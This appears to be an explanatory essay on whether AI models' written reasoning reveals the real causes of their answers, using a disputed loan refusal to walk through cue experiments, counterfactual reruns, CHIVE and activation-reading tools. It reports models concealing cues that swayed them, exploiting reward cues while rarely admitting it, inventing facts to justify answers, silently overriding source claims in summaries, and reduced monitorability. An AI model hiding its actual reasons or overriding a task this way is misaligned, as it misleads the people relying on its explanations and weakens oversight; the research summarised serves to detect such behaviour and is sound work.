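1. **Ask a question and store the answer.** Say the model picks C from four options.
2. **Ask it again with a planted cue** that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a professor favours B.
3. **Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the cue.** If the model still picks C, or switches to D, the cue had no visible effect.
4. **Count how many of the remaining rationales mention the cue.**

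Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions and it switches to the cued answer on 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 rationales mention the professor, the mention rate is 30%. With only 50 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 44%, so a second model that scored 40% might be no more likely to mention the cue than the first.

Some of the 50 answers would have moved anyway because of replay noise. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, estimate how many by looking at answers that move somewhere else. Say another 20 answers move to one of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the cue. That is 10 per option, so about 10 answers probably landed on the cue's option by chance too. The cue then caused only 40 moves, and 15 mentions in 40 cases make 37.5%. As a formula:

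Corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) × p))

Here p is the share of answers that move to the cue (0.25), q is the share that move to another option (0.1), and n is the number of options (4). The denominator is 0.8, so the result is 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.375.

The correction assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options and that no rationale in those cases mentions the cue, but both assumptions can fail. If the model mentioned the professor's agreement in 5 of the 10 chance moves, the true rate would be 10 in 40, or 25%, and the correction would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A more direct check is to repeat each question without the cue and count how often the answer moves to the same option.

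### From two models to twelve

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. In one test, the researchers included a few solved questions in the prompt as examples and reordered the options so that every example's right answer was (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, cues that pointed to wrong answers cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

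The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this result as ruling out one naive picture, in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. That reading seems fair, because a cue can affect the answer directly while the reasoning also affects it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of cue. When a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In separate training experiments, models learned to exploit cues to earn rewards, and in most of these experiments they mentioned the cues in fewer than 2% of cases.

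*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which answered exam questions in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers switched to the one the cue suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then reviewed the reasoning in 10,276 of these cases and classified it as relying on the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference, and two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

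The kind of cue mattered about as much as the model:

| Planted cue | Cases | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

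The top of the table is worrying for a lender because models disclosed ordinary cues least. An illness mentioned in a letter is ordinary context, closer to a professor's opinion than to a stolen answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The average disclosure rate over all cues could therefore be far from the rate for the cue that matters in a dispute.

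The cue also affects where a model acknowledges it. When a professor's opinion swayed the answer, Young found words related to that opinion in both the reasoning and the final answer in 58.8% of cases. When a supposed earlier answer swayed it, related words appeared in the reasoning alone in 72.2% of cases. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used cue-related words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 final answers.

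### The rate depends on who counts

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young offers three reasons for the difference: the newer cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed in the meantime, and the two judges applied different criteria. Young also did not correct the rates for chance moves.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) sorted the same 10,276 cases in three ways to isolate the effect of the judge. A search for 38 word patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a vote by three language models on the cases the search missed raised the share to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7%, as already mentioned.

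| Cases | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |

The search plus vote and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree about the professor mostly when the model writes that a professor suggested B, works through the problem, and says that it also arrives at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text gives the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer. In 883 cases, only the search plus vote found an acknowledgement of the professor, and in two cases, only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

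Claude's stricter reading suits an explanation record better. Someone who reads "I also arrive at B" will conclude that the analysis settled the matter, but the experiment kept the case because the answer changed when the professor was mentioned. Still, Claude's verdicts are not a gold standard, because no person labelled any of the cases. The alternative is limited too, because its three voting models received only the first 4,000 characters of each text, while the median reasoning of OLMo-3.1-32B was several times longer, at 3,290 tokens. The word search figures also need care, because the rates average 74.4% across the 12 models but about 82% across the five cues, although both sets should cover the same cases.

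The choice of method can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the search plus vote, which rates its rationales 98.9% faithful, but seventh under Claude, which rates them 68.3% faithful. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. A vendor and a competitor could each truthfully quote a different figure for Qwen. Young therefore recommends reporting a range from at least two methods, with the full instructions for any model used as a judge. Percentages from different papers can be used to compare models' openness only if the papers used the same cues and counted in the same way. Running Claude over all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, so a lender choosing between models could afford to repeat the comparison on its own material.

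### Removing sentences from the reasoning

A rationale can also fail because the written reasoning had no influence on the answer. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated their comparison of models of different sizes and found that the faithfulness measure, once corrected for models' preference for certain answer options, closely followed how often a model was right. This raises doubts about whether it measures faithfulness at all.

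*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time. It calls a sentence necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if that sentence alone restores the answer.

| Model | Task | Necessary sentences | Sufficient sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Is a film review positive? | 0.1% | 98.2% |
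| Claude Opus 4.6 | Is a film review positive? | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| o4-mini | Is a film review positive? | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | School maths | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | School maths | 92.5% | 6.7% |

Kimi solved 2% of the maths problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first. Its reasoning as a whole was therefore necessary, although hardly any single sentence was. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, and use "decorative" only for reasoning that neither improves the answers nor contains necessary sentences.

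A low figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the stated reasoning had no effect on the answer. As with deleting words from a letter, removing one of two sentences that each support the answer on their own doesn't change it. Two complete lines of reasoning would be enough to bring the figure down to zero, so Basu and Chakraborty are mistaken when they reply that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent lines to get as low as 0.1%. The answer may also stay the same because the model can still read the review and judge it again.

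The high figure for o4-mini is odd too. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed after seeing one sentence would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched its original answer in only 1.6% of cases. Reasoning alone can hardly explain that, but a fault in the test could, for example if the software counted unreadable replies as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty also acknowledge that the method works only if the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning.

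With an open-weight model, the lender could delete the sentence about irregular income from the model's reasoning, leave the letter as it is, and see whether the recommendation changes. A change would show that the sentence mattered, but the lender would learn little if the recommendation stayed the same.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) look for steps that influence the answer but aren't given as support for it. Suppose the model writes that a loan applicant was ill in spring and that her income varies, then recommends declining because of her income. If hiding the remark about her illness makes "decline" much less likely, the recommendation depended on that remark, even though the model didn't give it as a reason. On maths and multi-step questions, the model tended to be less certain of its answer when the answer depended more on such steps. This dependence had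 only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answer was correct, so a lender can't infer from a sound decision that the stated reasons produced it.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can test which concepts affect its answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to split the activations of five small models into thousands of features, which they treated as concepts. They compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active after it had reasoned, switched off the concepts that appeared in both cases, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large overlap did not reliably mean a large fall, and some concepts that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. A lender that uses a hosted model can't run this test because it can't access the activations.

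### Contradictions without a planted cue

Real loan applications don't contain planted hints, so hint experiments may exaggerate the problem. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without such hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, so its two explanations can't both be sound.

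The March 2025 version of the paper tested 7,400 such pairs, with ten answers collected for each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between its two questions and the model also leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with DeepSeek-R1 at 5.3%. A June 2025 revision reports much lower rates for a different set of models.

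In one pair of yes-or-no questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to say which of two films came out later. It answered yes to one version in all 25 runs and to the reversed version in 23 of 25, and it gave different release dates for the same film to make each answer fit. Further checks showed that the model didn't know the date. A lender could similarly ask the model whether an applicant's income is too irregular for the loan and, in a separate request, whether it is regular enough. Confident yes answers to both would show that the wording of the question influenced the answer.

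Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't settled whether the model chooses "yes" first and then invents a date, or whether the wording makes it recall a different date, which then leads to "yes". They think invention is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning began. But in 84.4% of the pairs they read from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, the model gave the same argument both times and failed to reverse its final yes or no, which looks more like a slip at the last step than an invented justification.

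More reasoning didn't always help. When Claude's reasoning budget rose from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, the share of unfaithful pairs rose from 3.2% to about 7.4%. The model often declined to answer for lack of information when the budget was small, but with the larger budget it kept reasoning and sometimes made up grounds for an answer.

### Reasoning that replaces the task

Even if a lender uses the language model only to summarise letters for a credit officer, the model can still alter what the officer learns. Suppose an applicant writes that a treatment has cured her, but the model has learned that the treatment doesn't work. The officer may then read in the summary that she is still ill.

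*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents that differed in only one claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. All 22 model versions summarised the claims they rejected less accurately than those they accepted. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures include refusals and open reframings, which the officer would notice. Claude mostly failed in these visible ways. But one version of the open-weight model Tulu-3 stated the opposite of the source, without warning, in 46.9% of its summaries of unsafe or socially sensitive claims.

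Asking for reasoning first widened the gap for some models, from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B. Zahraei and colleagues also sorted the reasoning that preceded the summaries. Claude most often argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written, which they call a rationalised override. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning usually discussed structure and style without mentioning that it was about to change the claim (a "silent override"). DeepSeek-V3 stayed with the task in 81.3% of cases.

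They regard the rationalised override as the most dangerous in practice because its reasoning looks responsible. The silent override seems worse for an investigator who has the full text, because GPT-4o's reasoning contains nothing to compare with the instruction to summarise. Claude's reasoning at least contains the cause of the change, and a reader who compares it with the instruction can see that the model did something else.

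### Tasks that need written reasoning

The strongest defence of chains of thought comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the text as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write about a cue it can use in a single step, but if using the cue takes several steps, the model has to write out some of them, where a reader can see them.

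METR first removed the problem of lucky guesses, which it suspected the Anthropic researchers' correction might sometimes miss. It replaced multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only those a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied one of 131 clues. An easy clue stated the answer, while a harder one might give it as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything, and told the models to use the clues because they otherwise tended to ignore them.

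In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue, METR found only three in which the text might have concealed what the model was doing. The standard was fairly generous, because reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of deciphering it. A text could pass even if it claimed that the calculation had come in a dream. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful, even with complex clues.

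METR also gave the reasoning, without the clue, to OpenAI's model o3 and asked whether the answer came from a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even with the easiest clues, it caught 99% on average. These results are impressive, but if only one run in a hundred used a clue, roughly four in five of the runs o3 flagged would be false alarms.

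This evidence supports using reasoning text to catch elaborate misconduct, such as an agent planning to sabotage its work. It gives much weaker support for using it to detect an illness's influence on the loan decision, because a model can count an illness against someone without reasoning about it in a scratchpad. o3 also had an advantage with the maths problems, because an answer without a derivation stands out. Irregular income is a complete and ordinary reason for refusing a loan, so nothing in the applicant's rationale shows that the illness was left out.

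METR tested models from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than earlier models, meaning that a monitor was less able to detect its behaviour from its reasoning.

### How people explain their own choices

People can also fail to name the real cause of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

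Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their choices often don't observe the cause. They pick one that seems likely, much as an onlooker would. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation named the same causes as the people who had been in it. The lender can check the loan rationale in a similar way, by showing the letter and the word "decline" to a different model or a clerk and asking for the probable reason. If they also answer "irregular income", the first model's rationale contains nothing that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

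The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people give better evidence when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. A model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and an explanation requested after its recommendation resembles explaining oneself afterwards. But unlike most people who think aloud, a model may have been trained with rewards for its final answer.

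Having a credit officer decide instead has limited benefit, because the officer's explanation is no more trustworthy than the model's and is harder to test. If the officer writes "irregular income", the illness may have swayed the officer too, and nobody can show the same officer the same letter 30 times with a fresh memory each time.

### What one stored rationale is worth

A disclosure rate describes many cases, but an investigator can use it to work out how much to learn from a single rationale. A rate of 30% or 70% doesn't mean that the rationale is 30% or 70% reliable. Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the illness influenced the recommendation, and that the model cites an illness as a reason 1% of the time when it had no influence. The table shows the investigator's revised estimate after reading the rationale, for two disclosure rates. All these numbers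 are invented.

| The rationale | If the model discloses 30% of such influences | If it discloses 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the illness as a reason | 88% | 95% |
| Doesn't mention the illness | 15% | 7% |

A rationale that admits to an embarrassing cause is therefore strong evidence of that cause, even from a model that rarely makes such admissions, but leaving the cause out is only weak evidence against it. At a disclosure rate of 30%, the lender's record, which cites only the irregular income, would lower from 20% to 15% the suspicion that the applicant's illness influenced the decision. That record alone should not be enough to reject her discrimination complaint.

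A rationale counts as admitting the illness's influence only if it presents the illness as a reason for the decision. A mention alone is weak evidence because some models repeat most of a letter before they decide. If a model mentioned the illness in 30% of the cases where it affected the decision and 20% of the cases where it didn't, a mention would raise the probability that the illness had an effect only from 20% to 27%.

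Published rates don't give a lender these numbers, because they come from exam questions with planted wrong answers. The lender could measure its own rates by adding a sentence about an illness to a few hundred old letters. It would keep the letters where the recommendation changes more often than random variation between reruns would explain, then count how many of their rationales give the illness as a reason. The lender should store the result with every rationale from that model, along with the model version, the wording of the cue, the counting method and the date. To check the applicant's own case, though, it would have to rerun her letter without the illness.

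## Rerunning a language model with an edited input

The lender deletes the sentence about the illness from the applicant's letter, changes nothing else, and runs the language model 30 times. The model recommends declining in 6 runs, compared with 27 of 30 for the original letter. Removing the illness cut the rate of refusals by 70 percentage points, although the model's rationale had cited only her irregular income.

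With so few runs, chance could have made the drop look larger or smaller than it is. The usual margin of error for a difference between two proportions is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.18

so the drop is 70 points, give or take 18. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would come up less than once in ten million comparisons.

Without the sentence, the model still declines in 6 of 30 runs, so the illness isn't the only thing that counts against her. But at least 21 of the 27 original refusals depended on the sentence. There is therefore at least a 78% chance that the illness made the difference in the applicant's own refusal, before allowing for the margin of error.

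### How to do a counterfactual run

1. Write down the suspected cause, the edit and the number of runs before starting.
2. Change only the suspected cause, and keep both versions of the full prompt.
3. Run both versions equally often, alternating between them, so that a change in the provider's servers affects both. Start a new conversation each time.
4. Compare the difference with the replay noise.
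5. Store every run, including those for edits that changed nothing.

Running the edited input in a new conversation matters because a model's earlier answer can affect its next one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that models often answered an edited question differently when the conversation still contained their original answer and the request to write the edit.

The last step prevents selective reporting. Someone who tries twenty edits that have no real effect, using the usual 5% significance threshold, should expect about one to look important by chance. If the file contains only that one, an investigator can't tell how many others the lender tried.

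### Edits that change more than one thing

Suppose the deleted sentence was "I was ill in the spring and missed two months of work." Deleting it removes the illness, but it also removes a gap in her earnings and makes the letter shorter. The edit is confounded, which means that any of these changes could explain the result. More edits can help separate them:

| Version of the letter | Declines in 30 runs | What it tests |
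|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | Nothing; it is the comparison |
| Sentence about the illness deleted | 6 | Illness and missed work together |
| "I was ill" changed to "I looked after my father" | 9 | Illness, with the missed work kept |
| Sentence about her street deleted | 26 | Whether any deletion matters |
| Sentence about irregular income deleted | 24 | The reason the model gave |

These invented results suggest that the model was reacting to the illness itself. If the third version had led to 25 refusals, the lender could fairly have said that the model was reacting to the missed work. The result for irregular income is within the replay noise, so the model's stated reason made no detectable difference while the illness was still in the letter. That reason could still explain some of the 6 refusals that remained without the illness. Deleting both sentences would test that.

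No edit changes only the detail being tested. Looking after a father, for example, may make the applicant seem responsible or likely to miss more work. Several different edits that support the same conclusion are therefore better evidence than one.

### Effects too small to see in one letter

A cause can also have a small effect on many decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such causes and tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested attributes that might influence decisions. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with a suggested attribute and one without, and the model under test decided on both.

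Only the pairs with different decisions carry information. Say the lender tests 1,000 old letters this way, running each version once. In 60 pairs the model declines only the version with an illness, and in 25 it declines only the version without one. If illness had no effect, these 85 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which the researchers used, measures how far they depart from that:

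(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 14.4

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 0.015% of the time. If the lender tested 20 attributes, it could divide the 5% standard by 20 to guard against false alarms, and this result would still easily meet the stricter standard. The illness raised the refusal rate by 3.5 percentage points.

In the loan test, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. When the decision differed between two versions of an application, the responses gave religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt.

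Finding a 3.7-point effect in a single letter would be far harder. If the model declined that letter about half the time, the lender would need nearly 3,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing many letters avoids running each one thousands of times, but it measures only the average effect, which could come from a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people.

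Some of the automated edits produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, even after the researchers used another model to remove confounded edits. About a third of the detected biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so a lender should repeat the test before acting on a small effect.

### Which decisions to test

At one cent per run, the five versions in the table would cost $1.50 per letter, or $15,000 a year for 10,000 letters. A large lender could afford that, but false alarms would be a problem. Testing four edits per letter would take 40,000 comparisons, and under the 5% standard as many as 2,000 could look like real effects by chance. A standard of 0.1% would reduce that to about 40, and the applicant's result would still meet it.

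Testing a random sample of letters costs much less. Running 1,000 letters twice, once with an illness mentioned and once without, would cost $20 and show whether mentioning an illness tends to make the model's decisions less favorable. It wouldn't show why the lender refused a particular applicant. To find that out, the lender has to test her own letter, and an applicant who complains usually names the cause to test.

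Most lenders would therefore do best to test a sample regularly and test individual letters when applicants dispute them. If the sample shows an effect, the lender should also review past refusals that mention the same thing, since those applicants may not know they have grounds to complain. Testing every decision makes more sense where decisions are few and serious, or where the provider is about to retire the model.

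### CHIVE: a search for unsuspected causes

The lender already suspected the illness. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for causes nobody has suspected, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
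2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways, and collects 30 new answers each time. Another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers kept those with an average of at least 8.

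Because the question stays fixed after the second stage, the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation.

Gemma-3-27B's error about the random-number function nearly vanished when the parameters were no longer called "max" and "min". The agent's other edits to the same prompt narrowed down the cause:

| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
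| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Request added to look for bugs | 43% |

The error depended mostly on having both names together, and other names that suggested limits also caused it. The surrounding code made no difference. In its report, the agent listed the request to look for bugs under "refuted" causes, although the request halved the error rate. The agent was testing whether Gemma had noticed the bug and kept quiet, and it may have been right to reject that idea, but a reader could easily miss how much the request helped. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the agent's written explanations as correct answers.

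### Turning the experiments into a test

From each investigation, the researchers took up to four claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded claims with changes in between because, with 30 answers per version, chance can move a rate by about 25 points.

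Under these rules, the claim about deleting the illness would be true (70 points) and the claim about deleting the irregular income would be false (10 points). A fall from 27 refusals to 18 would count as neither true nor false, although it would rarely happen by chance. The thresholds work well for building a test with clear answers, but a lender shouldn't use them to reject complaints.

The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce. For Gemma, these filters and a step to balance true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main findings were the same without the filters.

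An investigation cost about $1.90, of which $0.96 was for the experiments, $0.75 for the judging and $0.20 for the search for unexpected behaviour. This excludes the cost of running the model under study, which the researchers ran on their own servers. A simpler version with 10 answers per edit cost $0.90. Even if paying a provider to host the model doubled the price, a lender could afford an investigation for every complaint.

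CHIVE also works on models that reason before they answer. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and the explanation in its reasoning was that the show is popular. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Like the shoppers who picked the stockings on the right, the model gave a sensible reason that didn't mention position.

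CHIVE investigates behaviour that looks unexpected, but refusing someone with an irregular income looks normal. To find unfair refusals, a lender would have to change what the second stage looks for. CHIVE also misses rare behaviour, and its evaluation favours causes that a single edit can isolate. Most of the reported results come from models answering without a chain of thought.

### Asking the model which edit would matter

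The lender might save the cost of rerunning the model by asking it what would have changed its recommendation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on three simple tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers ran each model on all of them to find the smallest change that would reverse any prediction.

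When asked for a change without further conditions, the models nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. In the house-price task, OpenAI's o3 often had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million. In 46% of those cases it proposed the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is correct but almost useless, like telling the loan applicant that she would have been approved with ten times her income.

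When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

In all 1,000 trials, o3 correctly picked the nearest of four inputs, so the models weren't simply bad at comparing distances. Replay noise wasn't the main cause either. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful changes failed under every wording. In 30 chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the changed input. Telling it to do so raised the share of working changes only from 21% to 23%.

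### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues used the CHIVE experiments to train two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model saw one of its own answers and a proposed edit, then replied yes or no. The correct reply came from the experiment's result. Both models improved on new investigations and on planted hints, which the training data didn't target.

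The improvement was uneven. In one test, users asked whether the author of an online post had behaved badly and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always replied that its verdict would change without that opinion. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B never gave that answer before training, and afterwards gave it in only 11% of the cases where it was true. If the larger model denied that the illness had influenced it, the denial would therefore be weak evidence that it hadn't.

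The researchers tested whether a model can predict its own changes better than another model can. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and Llama predicted Qwen's changes as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. Earlier studies with planted hints disagree about whether models have this advantage, but a lender shouldn't give a model's prediction extra weight just because the model is predicting itself.

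Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

### Reading a model's activations

A different approach is to examine the model's activations while it reads the letter. People can't understand these numbers directly, so researchers have built several tools to interpret them.

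A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation down into a few features from a long, fixed list. People or other models label each feature from the texts that activate it most. A reading of the applicant's letter might contain "illness", "debt" and "formal correspondence". The reading will leave out any concept that has no feature on the list.

An **activation oracle** is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "What is the model thinking about?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle that named the secret word "tree" when given activations from a model trained to make users guess the word without writing it itself.

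A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation into text, and the other learns to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards them when the result is close to the original, which they measure as

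Share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. Their versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description with a good score can still contain false sentences. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, one description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than details, and trusted a claim more if it recurred at several tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that invented claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented quotations, because nobody can check them against the text. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens, so describing every token of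 a long letter would take a lot of computation.

### Attribution graphs and the addition example

An attribution graph is meant to show how features combine to produce a particular token. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of readable features, then trace how those features influenced each other and the output. Anthropic's researchers found that their substitute gave the same output as the original model only about half the time, so a graph can miss or distort what the original model did.

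*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025, compares these graphs to a wiring diagram of a brain. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph contained two parallel paths that together led to 95. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

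The answer was correct and the described method would also have produced it, so nobody could have found the mismatch by checking the arithmetic. The loan rationale could be wrong in the same way.

A graph can also correct a misleading trace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Someone who had only the trace might have thought the model misread the tool's output.

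Most graph methods explain a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes explaining behaviour over many tokens as a remaining challenge, and warns that a graph may show one real mechanism and miss others. For the loan, a graph of the word "decline" might be enough if the model answers immediately, but if it reasons first, the graph would also have to explain the text that led to that word.

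### Why the readings did not help in CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues tested the first three tools on the claims from CHIVE. A predictor model read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could use a tool up to five times per claim. The scores below, all for predictions about Gemma-3-27B, give the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

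| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, more tokens per call and different instructions didn't help either.

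The tools usually identified both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included that link in only three. In one case, Gemma requested data about "xqc", a streamer the user hadn't mentioned, after copying the name from another tool's default setting. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

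In the loan case too, the model's activations would probably contain something about illness after it read the letter, whether or not the illness affected the recommendation. A reading of those activations that mentions illness therefore can't settle the complaint.

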